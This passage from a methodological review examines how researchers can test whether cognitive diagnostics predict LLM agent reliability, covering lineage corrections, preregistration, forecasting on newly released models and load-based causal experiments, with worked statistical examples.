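S = Σ P₁(a)P₂(a) / √[Σ P₁(a)² × Σ P₂(a)²]

where P₁(a) and P₂(a) are the shares of continuations a by each model, and the sums run over all openings and continuations. The distance is −log S. If, after a single opening, one model continues with "the" 80% of the time and "a" 20% of the time, while the other uses each half the time, then S = .5/√(.68 × .5) = .86 and the distance is .15. Yax and colleagues found that 128 openings with 32 continuations each were a good compromise between precision and cost. They compared only the first four characters, because models divide words into tokens differently.

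The next step is to build a matrix V of expected correlations between the models' residuals. One reasonable choice is 1 on the diagonal and λS elsewhere, where λ lies between 0 and 1 and the researcher estimates it from the data. The regression coefficients are then

b = (XᵀV⁻¹X)⁻¹XᵀV⁻¹y

where y contains the reliability scores and X has a column of ones and a column of diagnostic scores. If λ is 0, this is ordinary regression. If two models have an expected correlation of .8, their average is worth only 2/1.8 = 1.1 independent models, but the difference between them has a fifth of the variance it would have for unrelated models. The regression therefore relies heavily on comparisons between close relatives. This is right if the distances are right, but it magnifies measurement noise if two models are less alike than the distance implies.

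Yax and colleagues tested the distance on 111 open and 45 closed models. It correctly recovered the tree of five Mistral derivatives whose history was public, and mostly grouped models by family. But it measures how similarly models behave, and similar behaviour can have causes other than shared descent. They also used it to predict benchmark scores for families left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of .68. Controlling for a distance that contains so much information about ability could remove part of the relation a researcher wants to measure, just as an overly broad control for general ability can.

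### Undisclosed and mixed lineage

All of these methods need information about lineage that developers often don't publish. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two models. A study that grouped models by company would treat this pair as independent.

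Outputs can't always show whether models are related. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models for one-word answers to 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", eight times each. Of the 93 models with relatives in the panel, 56 were most similar to a relative in their unusual answers, compared with 43 expected from the models' general tendencies. But after Parikh allowed for those tendencies, none of the 5,460 pairs of models stood out on its own. Lineage is even harder to infer for closed models, because chat interfaces add hidden text to the prompt. Yax and colleagues could query only 14 of their 45 closed models without this hidden text.

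Lineage can also be mixed. DeepSeek made the 7B and 14B versions of its R1 model by training Qwen models on the full R1's outputs, so they have Qwen weights and a DeepSeek teacher. The March score-tracking study labels them DeepSeek. Labeling them Qwen would increase the Qwen family from six models to eight and reduce the panel's effective size from about ten to about eight. A lineage tree can't show that a model has two parents, which is also a problem for models made by merging weights.

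Researchers can at least check whether their conclusion depends on how they group models. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, splitting Qwen into three generations changed the correlation only from .893 to .883. For CogBattery, Hou and colleagues merged 28 family labels into 23 and repeated some analyses with the original labels. A study of agent reliability should compare its results when models are grouped by company, by base weights and by known teacher model, and should put any suspiciously similar pair in one group.

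### Designs that hold lineage fixed

Instead of correcting for lineage afterwards, a researcher can compare models that share it.

| Design | Mostly held fixed | What still varies |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes within one family | Developer, training text, recipe | Size and most abilities |
| Checkpoints from one training run | Size, architecture, recipe | Amount of training and most abilities |
| Fine-tuned variants of one base | Base weights, size | Later training, answer format, habits with tools |

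The March panel shows the weakness of comparing models of different sizes within a family. By the labels in the published table, its 20 models form 23 pairs within families, three of which have equal agent scores. Parameter count puts 19 of the other 20 pairs in the right order, and the score-tracking probe puts 18 in the right order. As with the Qwen models alone, the probe's success within families therefore adds nothing to what size already predicts, although it looks like strong evidence after controlling for lineage.

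Comparing checkpoints of one model holds size constant, but nearly everything improves during training, so two abilities can rise together without either depending on the other. Abilities can also change abruptly. In a BLOOM model with 1.1 billion parameters, Holmström and colleagues found that two measures of shared language representation jumped together between training steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ten checkpoints on either side of such a jump would show a high correlation that reflects only one event.

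Correlating the changes in scores between successive checkpoints is more informative than correlating the scores themselves, but it needs very precise scores because the changes are small. Repeating the analysis on another training run adds limited evidence, because the same coincidental correlation can appear in both runs if they tend to acquire abilities in a similar order. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which models learn roughly 100 tasks and found rank correlations of .43 to .58 within the OLMo 2 family and .75 to .87 within Pythia.

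Fine-tuned variants offer the closest comparison, because they can have the same size and pretraining and still behave differently. DeepSeek's V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base, but in Parikh's census, V3-0324 gave eight identical answers in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in seven. However, later training changes many things at once. A variant trained on agent transcripts may become better at following formats, calling tools and tracking state, and any of these could make it more reliable. Researchers who train the variants themselves can randomly assign the training data and give every variant the same amount of training. This removes accidental differences between recipes but not the side effects of the data.

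### Whether open checkpoints can do agent tasks

Several open projects now publish the checkpoints that these designs need. OLMo 3.1 32B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B have checkpoints from the end of each stage of post-training, and SmolLM3 3B has checkpoints from three stages of training. But no one appears to have published agent scores across such a series of checkpoints.

On the longest tasks in the study by Khanal and colleagues, Qwen3 32B still succeeded about half the time, but Llama 3.1 8B hardly ever did. These results are a rough guide to other models of similar size. They suggest that the final version of OLMo 3.1 32B may be capable enough to produce a useful range of agent scores, while the 7B and 8B suites would probably produce many zeros on long tasks.

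Early checkpoints are a bigger problem even at 32B, because a model that has not yet learned to follow instructions can hardly operate in a harness. When Parikh scored how unusual OLMo 3.1 32B's one-word answers were, the average fell from 5.88 bits for the base model to 2.44 after the first stage of fine-tuning on example answers, and only to 2.15 by the end of training. Part of the first drop came from the model learning to answer at all. In an agent study, the same fine-tuning stage could raise both diagnostic and agent scores from near zero and create a strong correlation by itself.

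A researcher could give every pretraining checkpoint the same short instruction and tool-use training before testing it. Differences in agent scores would then also depend on how much each checkpoint gained from that training. A sensible pilot would try this on the first and last checkpoints with short agent tasks, and test the rest only if both score above the floor.

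## Fixing the analysis in advance and testing on models not yet released

A study of a diagnostic involves many choices, such as how to group models into families and which benchmarks to put in the control index. A researcher who makes these choices after seeing the results can end up choosing the combination that makes the diagnostic look best, even without meaning to. Pre-registration limits this by having the researcher write down the hypothesis, methods and analysis, and deposit a dated copy with a public registry, before collecting the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan before the data exist and, if it accepts the plan, agrees in principle to publish the study whatever the result.

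An analysis is confirmatory if it tests a hypothesis using a method the researcher fixed beforehand, and exploratory if the researcher looks through the data for patterns. For example, a researcher who checks twelve kinds of task and finds that a diagnostic predicts success only on database tasks has done an exploratory analysis. The pattern may be real, but the usual p-value doesn't account for how many kinds of task were checked, so the researcher has to test the pattern again on new models.

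Psychologists adopted pre-registration after many of their findings failed to replicate. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, cites a large project in which 97% of the original studies had significant results but only 36% of the replications did. She also cites evidence that pre-registered studies report smaller effects and more null results. Researchers who pre-register may be more careful in other ways, so pre-registration may not explain the whole difference.

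### How quickly the choices multiply

A study of a state-tracking diagnostic could reasonably take any of the options below.

| Choice | Three defensible options |
|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Formal, casual, average of both |
| Output limit | 16, 64 or 512 tokens |
| Parser | Exactly one integer, first integer, last integer |
| Excluded models | None, those under 1 billion parameters, those with many truncated answers |
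| Agent score | Average success, success on every run, success on long tasks |
| Control | Single-step arithmetic, cancellation items, benchmark index |
| Coefficient | Pearson, Spearman, Kendall |

Seven analysis choices with three options each give 3⁷ = 2,187 possible analyses. If the diagnostic were unrelated to reliability, about 109 of them (5%) would still be significant at the 5% level on average. Many of the analyses would give similar answers because they share data, but even if they were equivalent to only 20 independent tests, the chance of at least one significant result would be 1 − .95²⁰ = 64%. With 20 models, the best of 20 diagnostics unrelated to reliability would still show a correlation with it of about .43 on average.

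Some of these choices have already changed a conclusion. In *WMIP*, leaving out the four models with many truncated answers made state tracking a slightly better predictor of tool use than arithmetic. Both analyses are defensible, so a researcher who had seen both could have justified reporting whichever fitted the hypothesis.

Vaccaro ran a larger demonstration on anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a later estimate towards it. She combined nine models, three system prompts, three distances between the number and the answer, three ways of presenting the number, five questions and two rules for outliers, for a total of 2,430 combinations. The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the number, to above 1, while people typically score between .3 and .6. A researcher could have picked results from three models that all showed human-like anchoring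 and presented them as a robustness check. Part of the spread may reflect real differences in how easily a number sways each model. The demonstration therefore shows how widely results can vary with the researcher's choices, but it doesn't measure how often selecting among them leads to a false conclusion.

For studies in which a language model labels texts, *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) defines the risk more precisely as the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable configuration gives a wrong conclusion. Estimating that probability requires cases where the correct conclusion is known, and no one knows the true relation between a diagnostic and agent reliability.

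The problem is worse for diagnostics because agent runs cost far more than a short diagnostic. Researchers therefore tend to reuse the agent scores they have, and can easily try many versions of the diagnostic against them.

### What to freeze

The table gives example entries for a study that tests whether a state-tracking diagnostic improves forecasts of agent reliability.

| Decision | Example entry |
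|---|---|
| Model inclusion | Every general-purpose model that accepts tool calls, costs less than a stated price per token and comes out in 2027, with at most two per family |
| Versions and settings | The dated version available on release day, default temperature, medium reasoning effort, 32,000 output tokens |
| Harness | One numbered version, with the same tools and at most 200 turns per run |
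| Primary diagnostic | Average accuracy on 200 newly generated tracking items in five listed wordings |
| Primary criterion | Probability of success on all of four runs, estimated from eight runs of each of 100 tasks |
| Truncated answers and refusals | Rerun once with the same settings, then count as wrong; repeat the analysis without models where this affects over 20% of items |
| Control variables | The average of ten named benchmarks, none of them agentic; as a separate comparison, single-step items in place of the diagnostic |
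| Primary analysis | Reduction in average absolute forecast error when the diagnostic joins the benchmark average, with an interval from resampling families |
| Smallest effect of interest | A reduction of 2 percentage points |
| Result against the hypothesis | The whole 95% interval lies below 2 points |

The rule for including models must be exact enough for an outsider to apply it to any new release. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) recommends naming eligible families, setting checkable thresholds and stating what happens when a developer launches a new family. The paper's rule for invalid answers was to rerun each one once, drop it if it was still invalid, and discard any model with more than 50% invalid answers. That works when a model is only a tool for labelling data. In a reliability study, a refusal is part of the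 behaviour being measured, and dropping it would make an agent that often refuses look more reliable than it is.

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest one that would change what someone does. A developer choosing between models whose reliability differs by five or ten points would gain little from forecasts that are 0.3 points more accurate, even if the improvement were statistically significant. With a threshold of 2 points, an interval for the improvement from 2.5 to 6 would support using the diagnostic, one from −1 to 1.5 would count against it, and one from −1 to 5 would leave the question open. Without a threshold, supporters of the diagnostic could blame every null result on the study being too small.

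The threshold also determines the sample size. *Progressive Disclosure for LLM-Maintained Wiki Knowledge Bases* (2026) set a margin of 0.5 and found a standard deviation of about 1.19 in a pilot, which meant about 90 observations in each of the two groups for 80% power. For the example study, suppose that the reduction in error varies from model to model with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the diagnostic is in fact useless, an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point benefit requires

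N = [(1.96 + .84) × 5 / 2]² = 49 models,

and more if some of them are related.

A researcher could get around preregistration by trying hundreds of versions in private and registering only the one with the best result. Vaccaro's template therefore includes questions about how many prompts the researcher tried, on which models, and whether the results shaped the hypothesis. These questions can't prevent lying, but they can remind honest researchers to report details they may not realise are relevant, such as fifteen rounds of prompt adjustment. She also suggests registering a whole set of analyses with a rule for combining them. For the example study, this could mean registering one primary analysis plus the median and range of results across all 2,187 analyses.

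### Plans and what became of them

Several language-model studies from 2026 had registered plans, and some departed from them substantially. The plan for *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what models leave out in clinical answers, called for a structured evaluation of every response in the main run and excluded pilot data. Only 245 of the 3,600 main-run responses received these scores, and the analysis also used 540 scores from a pilot. The researchers replaced a planned significance test with a qualitative description and skipped a planned check against physicians' ratings. The paper discloses these changes by listing each planned test beside the one the researchers ran. Without a registered plan, the combined 785 scores might have looked like the intended sample.

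Administrative mistakes can also weaken a registration. *Progressive Disclosure* uploaded an old draft of its plan, which the registry didn't allow it to replace. The draft specified 1,440 runs, while the final plan specified 960 and explained the reduction. The paper disclosed the mistake and published both versions.

A registration must predate the results to show that they didn't influence the choice of methods. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that its registration was filed after the analysis was finished, so that registration only documents the methods. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) locked prompts, pass criteria and grading scripts in a version-control system before testing three models. Any criterion later found to be flawed stayed in place as the reference for those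 experiments. The owner of such a system can rewrite its history, so an outside party should also hold a dated copy.

A plan also needs a rule for deviations. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) uses an unusually strict one, under which any recorded deviation makes every confirmatory claim "descriptive only". The researchers applied it to their own fourth study. This rule stops researchers from deciding which deviations matter to suit themselves, but a trivial deviation can leave a study with no confirmatory results. A milder rule would let claims stay confirmatory if the researchers recorded the change before seeing any criterion scores.

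The closest example to a registered report is *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026). Its researchers sealed the introduction, methods and full analysis plan with outside timestamps before randomly assigning conditions. They completed 320 samples in each of two stages and reported that neither stage supported the hypothesis. Unlike a registered report, though, a timestamp involves no expert review that could catch a weak design in time to change it. No registered report on cognitive diagnostics and agent reliability appears to exist. Evaluators may face more pressure to plan ahead because the reporting scheme *Evaluation Cards* (2026) asks whether they publicly registered the design before building the evaluation.

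### Forecasting models that do not exist yet

Even a registered analysis of existing models leaves a problem, because the researcher may already know how well those models do as agents. The strongest design is to register a prediction equation and apply it to models released afterwards. A researcher could fit two equations to current models, here with invented numbers on scales from 0 to 100:

forecast without the diagnostic = 10 + .70 × benchmark average

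forecast with the diagnostic = 5 + .55 × benchmark average + .25 × diagnostic score

When a new model comes out, the researcher first measures its benchmark average and diagnostic score, publishes both forecasts, and only then runs the agent tasks. For a model with a benchmark average of 80 and a diagnostic score of 40, the forecasts are 66 without the diagnostic and 59 with it. If the model's reliability turns out to be 57, the diagnostic reduces the error from 9 points to 2. For comparison, a third equation could use the discriminant control in place of the diagnostic.

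Testing a fixed equation on models not yet released is prediction in the strict sense, because no one could have known those models' criterion scores when the researcher fixed the equation. It also prevents the researcher from tuning the prompts or the equation to those scores. If an equation fit last year's models only because a prompt happened to rank them in the right order, it will lose that fit on new ones.

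Adding a held-out model to an old correlation is a much weaker test than running a preset analysis on new models. Hou and colleagues fixed their two main analyses before collecting the later models in their March panel, and they also withheld Llama 3.1 70B. Adding it raised tau from .612 to .627, but one model adds only 20 pairs to the existing 190. Ignoring ties, tau would still have been about .46 if the probe had ordered all 20 new pairs wrongly.

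Ruan and colleagues ran a prospective test, though not of a cognitive diagnostic. In May 2024 they published equations that predict performance on harder tasks from ordinary benchmark scores. By September they had collected 20 newly released models from eight families, including Llama 3.1 405B. The forecasts matched the new models' results well on tasks such as unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. Forecasts for mathematics problems without written reasoning were somewhat inaccurate, but still better than forecasts from training compute. The researchers also registered equations for two collections of agent tasks, but did not report testing these on the new models.

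Thomas and colleagues tested how well waiting for a new model protects against manipulation. They imagined a researcher who wants to show that language models wrote some peer reviews from 2020, before such models were widely available, or that people ate less on the second of two ordinary days. This researcher tries 11 combinations of prompt and settings until a model's labels support the false claim by at least 3 percentage points. Across 20 models, a combination that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diets. They registered their plan on 25 March 2026, and Grok 4.20 came out six days later. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20.

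The published results suggest that many of these successes were luck. In the diet task, 24% of all usable results crossed the threshold, compared with 27% of those that followed a success with the same combination. A combination that had just worked was hardly more likely than average to work again. For the reviews, the figures were 12% and 26%, so some manipulations carried over. Testing on a new model removes the advantage of luck but only part of the advantage of a prompt that biases many models in the same way.

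In that study, one new model was enough for a test because it labelled 100 items, but a study of a diagnostic gets only one data point from each new model. The four developers that Thomas and colleagues followed released 20 eligible models in 293 days. At that rate, 49 models would take about two years. Ruan and colleagues found 20 new open models in about four months, which would shorten the wait to about ten months, but models from the same family would each add less evidence.

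### What can go wrong while waiting

While the researcher waits for new models, test items can leak into training data. If only the diagnostic leaks, new models will score higher on it without becoming more reliable, and a valid equation will appear to fail. If the agent tasks leak too, models trained on both sets of items will do better on both than other models, which creates a false correlation. The researcher can register the program that generates diagnostic items and produce new items for each model. Agent tasks are harder to replace, so the researcher should keep them private and register only a hash, a short code that can later be used to prove the file has not changed.

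Developers can withdraw a model or change it without changing its name. A study should finish both the diagnostics and the agent runs within a fixed period, such as 30 days after release, and save all inputs and outputs. It should report any model withdrawn before the agent runs are complete.

A harness can also become outdated, for example when new models use a different format for tool calls. If the researcher updates it, the update itself may raise scores. The researcher can estimate this effect by rerunning several older models in both versions, and the plan should state how large an effect would require separate analyses.

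The biggest practical threat is that models reach the maximum. One of the agent equations registered by Ruan and colleagues shows the problem:

log-odds of AgentBench score = 2.34 MMLU + .82 ARC-C + .32 HellaSwag + .54 Winogrande + .60 TruthfulQA − .42 GSM8K + 2.63 HumanEval − 6.37

The seven names are ordinary benchmarks, scored from 0 to 1. A model with full marks on all seven has log-odds of .46, or a forecast of about 62% after a small adjustment. The equation therefore gives nearly the same forecast to all models close to full marks, however much they differ as agents. Vaccaro handles such cases with a rule set in advance, such as switching to harder backup items if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%. For a prediction equation, the researcher would also have to give both sets of items to some of the same models to put the scores on one scale.

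### Whether the field moves too fast

One reasonable objection to pre-registration is that the models, harnesses and tests in the plan will be obsolete by the time the study ends. According to Vaccaro, Horton and colleagues also object that pre-registration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, since anyone can rerun it. She replies that low cost makes it easier to search for a favourable result, and that rerunning the final version doesn't reveal earlier versions.

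Frequent model releases are only partly a problem for an analysis fixed in advance. The plan can specify rules for including models instead of naming them, so that new releases supply new cases. For the models that Thomas and colleagues tracked, the median wait for the next release was about ten days. But collecting enough models for a correlation takes many months, and in that time a better diagnostic may appear or the agent tasks may become too easy.

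Researchers could work in rounds of about six months, each with its own registered equation, tests and harness. They would publish the results of every round and combine the reductions in forecast error using a rule they chose before the first round. Between rounds, they could explore the data freely and adopt a better diagnostic. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) similarly recommends that independent teams run the same specification on later releases. A single round with 15 models would rarely be conclusive, but several teams using the same rules could reach 49 models much sooner than one team.

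## Degrading a capacity through the task and the context

Even a diagnostic that correctly forecasts the reliability of new models may measure something that agents don't use, because models differ in many ways at once and statistical controls account for only some of these differences.

An experiment within one model avoids this problem. The researcher randomly assigns each run to a condition that taxes the capacity or to one that doesn't, and keeps the weights, harness and tasks otherwise the same. Any difference in average success beyond chance then comes from the condition. Researchers can tax a capacity by changing the task or the text the model reads. This requires no access to the weights, so it also works with closed models.

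### Comparing runs that differ by chance

Runs of one model on one task also differ without any intervention, but those differences alone don't establish causes. In *Don't Lose the Thread* (2026), agents working on GAIA tasks could reset their context. Before special training, failed runs averaged 4.80 resets and successful runs 2.05. These counts could mean that resets lose information and cause failures. *Don't Lose the Thread* suggests the reverse, which fits the counts equally well: a run that is going badly accumulates clutter, and this leads to a reset.

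A more ambitious attempt comes from Lee (2026), in *Capable but Unreliable*, which claims to identify a causal mechanism of agent failure. Lee used published runs from Toolathlon, a benchmark on which 22 models each attempted 108 tool-use tasks three times. The analysis concerns the 515 combinations of model and task with both successes and failures. For each task, Lee listed the tools that appear in more than half of the successful runs by models from other families. A run's adherence to this list is

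adherence = tools in both the run and the list / tools in either.

If the list has three tools and a run uses two of them plus two others, its adherence is 2/5 = .40. In the 488 combinations with enough data, adherence was .060 higher in successful runs than in failed ones (95% interval .043 to .077). The gap was close to zero in the first half of the runs and grew towards the end. Lee argues that the runs share a model and task and differ only through random sampling, and concludes that drifting away from the usual tools causes failure.

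Random sampling rules out differences in ability and task difficulty, but it doesn't assign adherence, so one chance event in a run can affect both adherence and success. An agent that misreads a file may call unusual tools to look for data it already has, and then fail because of the misreading. The late growth of the gap fits this explanation well, since an agent in trouble is likely to try other tools. Lee acknowledges that an unobserved difference between runs could raise both adherence and success, and proposes testing this by copying runs three quarters of the way through, steering one copy back towards the usual tools and leaving the other alone.

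The paper also estimates that restarting the third of runs with the lowest adherence at that point would raise their success rate from 44.9% to 53.7%. Lee did not restart any runs, and the estimate assumes that restarted runs would reach the adherence of successful ones. By Lee's counts, the average success rate in the 515 combinations is 49.4%, so an ordinary fresh attempt should gain only about half of the estimated 8.8 points.

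### What a causal test has to include

Suppose an agent manages shared records. The targeted load adds many changes to records the agent will need later, and the control load adds the same number of changes, described at the same length, to records the agent will never use. The table gives invented results in percent.

| Condition | State-tracking diagnostic | Single-step arithmetic | Agent success |
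|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 90 | 95 | 70 |
| Targeted load | 55 | 93 | 45 |
| Control load | 88 | 92 | 65 |
| Targeted load, current values shown | 87 | 93 | 66 |

The fall in the diagnostic score from 90 to 55 is the manipulation check. It confirms that the load impaired what the diagnostic measures, while arithmetic hardly changed. If the diagnostic score had not fallen, unchanged agent success would be uninformative, because the load might have been too weak. To get both scores without disturbing the agent, the researcher can save a session, ask the test questions in a copy and continue the original.

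Agent success fell by 25 points under the targeted load and by 5 points under the control load. The 20-point difference is the specific effect, which extra reading and clutter don't explain.

Testing the added load at several levels gives stronger evidence than testing it at one. If 50 extra changes lower the diagnostic score a little and 200 lower it a lot, agent success should also fall a little at 50 and a lot at 200. This pattern would prove little without a control load at the same levels, because 200 changes are also more disruptive in general.

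In the last row, the rescue condition, the agent sees the current values after every change. The task is as long and cluttered as before, but the agent no longer has to keep track of the values, and its success returns to 66%. The display should help much less under the control load. If it helps equally in every condition, its benefit is not specific to tracking the values.

Even if a study finds a specific effect and a rescue, record-keeping tasks may simply be more fragile, so that anything demanding would damage them most. A double dissociation can rule this out by adding a second load and a second kind of task. For example, extra state changes might lower success on record-keeping but not on choosing among many tools, while longer lists of tools have the opposite effect. If record-keeping were simply more fragile, both loads would damage it more than tool choice.

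### Trying the logic on programs with known defects

Anand, Wang and Du (2026), in *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?*, checked this kind of test on short programs with defects they had built in. Each task requires eight operations. For each operation, the program has to pick the option that matches the current value of one of up to eight counters. Each correct choice changes a counter by a stated amount, and a single wrong choice ends the task. They varied the number of counters, the number of options, the longest chain of prerequisites, and whether the program saw all current values after each step. Because the number of operations was fixed, a heavier load did not make the task longer.

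The table gives the change in success, in percentage points, from the lightest to the heaviest level of each load. Each figure is an average over the levels of the other loads.

| Program | Prerequisite chain, 1 to 8 | Options, 2 to 8 | Counters, 1 to 8 | Current values hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Remembers only two counters | 0 | −1.5 | −49.4 | −48.9 |
| Checks one option, then guesses | 0.1 | −100 | −0.1 | 0 |
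| Ignores prerequisites | −100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each load impaired almost only the program with the matching defect. The program that remembers two counters succeeded on every task when the current values were displayed, but on only about 1.2% of tasks with eight counters when they were not. The display had no effect on the program that checks a single option.

Several follow-up runs show how such a test can mislead. In one, the tasks had four or eight counters, but every operation depended on the same counter. The forgetful programs succeeded every time because they needed to remember only that one. Another program worked out all the answers before its first step, so it didn't need to remember the counters during the task. An agent that writes itself a plan could do the same. If a load doesn't change that agent's success, the researcher can conclude only that the agent doesn't need the capacity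 when it can plan ahead.

Withholding information is also different from increasing the load on memory. When the counters changed at random and the program could read them only at the start, even the unrestricted program had to guess seven of the eight choices. With four options per choice, it would guess all seven correctly on average once in 4⁷ = 16,384 attempts, and better memory could not improve that rate.

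Anand and colleagues also included a sham version of a rescue. A program that checked four options but ignored three of the results succeeded on 0.59% of four-option tasks, as often as one that checked a single option. A program that used all four results always succeeded. A similar sham would be useful when a researcher gives an agent more tokens for reasoning, since the extra tokens might help in ways unrelated to the capacity.

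The evidence from language models is much weaker. A Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters completed none of 256 tasks, so no load could lower its success. GPT-6 Luna completed two of three tasks with the values displayed and none of three without. In a later set of 16 tasks, it completed six of eight with the values displayed and two of eight without, a difference that could still be due to chance (p = .13). In the same set, Luna did better with eight counters than with one. The method can diagnose simple programs, but nobody has yet shown that it can diagnose an agent built on a language model.

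### Outdated values and earlier mistakes

Experiments on language models have mostly applied loads to short synthetic tasks. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a test of proactive interference, in which older information makes newer information harder to recall. A model reads a stream of changing values for up to 46 categories. The value for "visual art" might change from Braque to Pollock to Basquiat. The model must then report the latest value in each category.

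With 46 categories and 3 to 400 updates in each, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates. With a moderate number of updates, models often gave an earlier value from the right category, which is the error expected from interference. But when the researchers grouped the updates by category instead of mixing them, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to some number of updates and then collapsed. An experiment that tests only one or two update counts could therefore find either no effect or total failure.

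More updates also make the input longer. To separate the two effects, Wang and Sun fixed the stream at 46 categories with 125 or 350 updates each and varied how many categories the model had to report. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two categories and scored below 5% with 46, so length can't be the whole explanation. But this control changes the number of answers and leaves the number of outdated values per category the same. A closer control would keep the length and the question constant and replace outdated values with changes to irrelevant categories.

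Telling models to forget earlier values changed accuracy by less than ten points at 100 updates, and errors clustered around the values just before the instruction. Inserting a mock exchange, in which a user asks for the current values, an assistant answers, and the user starts a new task, worked better. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash was as accurate at 150 updates as it had been at 30 to 45. The mock exchange works by making the model disregard the earlier text, but many agents still need that text.

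Wang and Sun interpret resistance to interference as working-memory capacity because the two are correlated in people. They did not check this interpretation with a separate working-memory test in models, and they measured retrieval, not success at agent tasks.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) came closer to a complete design. Models received a dictionary that assigns a number to each word. On every turn, the model was given a word and had to add its number to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount, even if the previous total was wrong.

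The researchers then wrote artificial histories with a chosen share of wrong totals. This share is the dose, and a history without mistakes is the control for length. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of mistakes rose. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after a history without mistakes but got worse after one with mistakes. Qwen3 models with written reasoning switched on stayed accurate even when every earlier total was wrong. For models without written reasoning, removing the earlier turns reduced the drop in accuracy.

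It is less clear which capacity the faulty histories degrade. A hundred wrong totals also serve as examples of how to answer, so a model may continue the pattern without having lost any ability to add or remember. Sinha and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They also report the effect in agent benchmarks, including GAIA, but their controlled result is for running totals.

### Distractors and changed rules

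Some experiments have applied loads to agents directly. *No More, No Less* (2026) put distractors in the workspace of agents that use a computer terminal, and varied their relevance to the task rather than their number. MiniMax-M2.7 resisted 88% of distractors that had nothing to do with the task, 68% of those that matched the workspace and 50% of those written to fit the task. Many of the agents that acted on a distractor still completed the main task, so a criterion based only on task completion would miss much of the damage.

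*Lost in the Noise* (2026) compares random text with passages chosen to be misleading. The misleading passages did the most damage to most models, but random text also lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on BBQ, a test of social bias, from 94.0% to 60.5%. Without the random-text condition, researchers would have attributed this general effect of clutter to a failure to resist misleading information. In *ComplexMCP* (2026), several agents succeeded less often as the number of irrelevant tools grew. The same caution applies there, because extra tools give the agent more options to reject and also lengthen the prompt.

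In Ye's set-shifting test, the working tools can return to the familiar group A or change to the unfamiliar group C. MiMo-V2.5 completed 99% of turns after a return to A but only 60% after a change to C, so its difficulty was finding an unfamiliar group rather than leaving the old one. DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 94% when nothing changed, 75% after a return to A and 66% after a change to C, so most of its drop occurred even when the tools were familiar.

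Ye's instruction to switch tools after a failure worked for only some of the models. After a change to group C, the instruction reduced the share of turns without any call to the working group from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek. The share fell only from 61% to 52% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, and it rose from 34% to 44% for MiMo.

### How many runs the comparison needs

In the invented example, agent success is .70 intact, .45 under the targeted load and .65 under the control load. The specific effect is

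(.70 − .45) − (.70 − .65) = .65 − .45 = .20.

The intact rate cancels out, so the researcher needs enough runs to separate .45 from .65. For 80% power at the two-sided 5% level, the number of independent runs in each condition is

n = 2.80² × (.45 × .55 + .65 × .35) / .20² ≈ 93.

The usual test of two proportions requires a few more, so it is reasonable to plan for about 95. The estimate would still be rough, with a 95% interval from about .06 to .34. Fewer intact runs are enough to show that the agent can do the tasks at all.

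Runs that share tasks are not fully independent. If the agent attempts the same tasks in both conditions, differences in their general difficulty cancel out, but the load may still affect some tasks more than others. The variance of the estimated effect is

variance = D/T + W/(TR)

where T is the number of tasks, R the number of runs of each task in each condition, and D the variance of the true effect across tasks. W is the variance between runs of the same task, added over both conditions, which here is at most .475. The standard error has to be about .20/2.80 = .071. If the effect has a standard deviation of .20 across tasks, 20 tasks with eight runs each are enough, which makes 160 runs per condition. With seven tasks, no number of runs would be enough, because D/T alone gives a standard error of .076.

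### When a load makes everything harder

The main weakness of these experiments is that a load on one capacity also makes the task harder in general. Extra state changes increase the demand on memory, but they also add text, distract the agent from its goal and create more chances to misread something. A control load removes this problem only if it is equally disruptive in all those other ways, which is hard to establish. The researcher can't match the loads by their effect on agent success, because that would remove the difference the experiment is meant to detect.

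Small mismatches between the target load and the control load matter on long tasks. If an agent succeeds at each step with probability p and never recovers from a mistake, it succeeds over t steps with probability pᵗ. Lowering p from .99 to .98 would lower success over 50 steps from 61% to 36%. If the control load lowers p by just one percentage point less than the target load does, the study could therefore show an apparent specific effect of that size.

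A better check is to match the two loads on tasks that don't need the capacity, then compare them on new tasks, some that need it and some that don't. Suppose success on tasks that require tracking is .65 under the control load and .45 under the targeted load, while on tasks without tracking it is .66 and .64. Success is then .20 lower under the targeted load on tracking tasks and .02 lower on the others, a difference of .18. General difficulty would have lowered success on both kinds of task, if they are otherwise equally fragile. This check needs about 225 independent runs for each of the four combinations of load and task type, or 900 in total.

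Loads can also change how answers are scored. When Willette and colleagues removed the line numbers from their long lists, the scoring program had to match entries by position, so one omitted entry could make all the later ones count as wrong. Part of the loss in accuracy may therefore come from the scoring rule rather than from models losing their place more often.

### From one model to several

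A specific effect in one model shows that this model depends on the capacity when it performs these tasks in this harness. Another model may keep notes, recompute values when needed, or have enough spare capacity that the load makes no difference.

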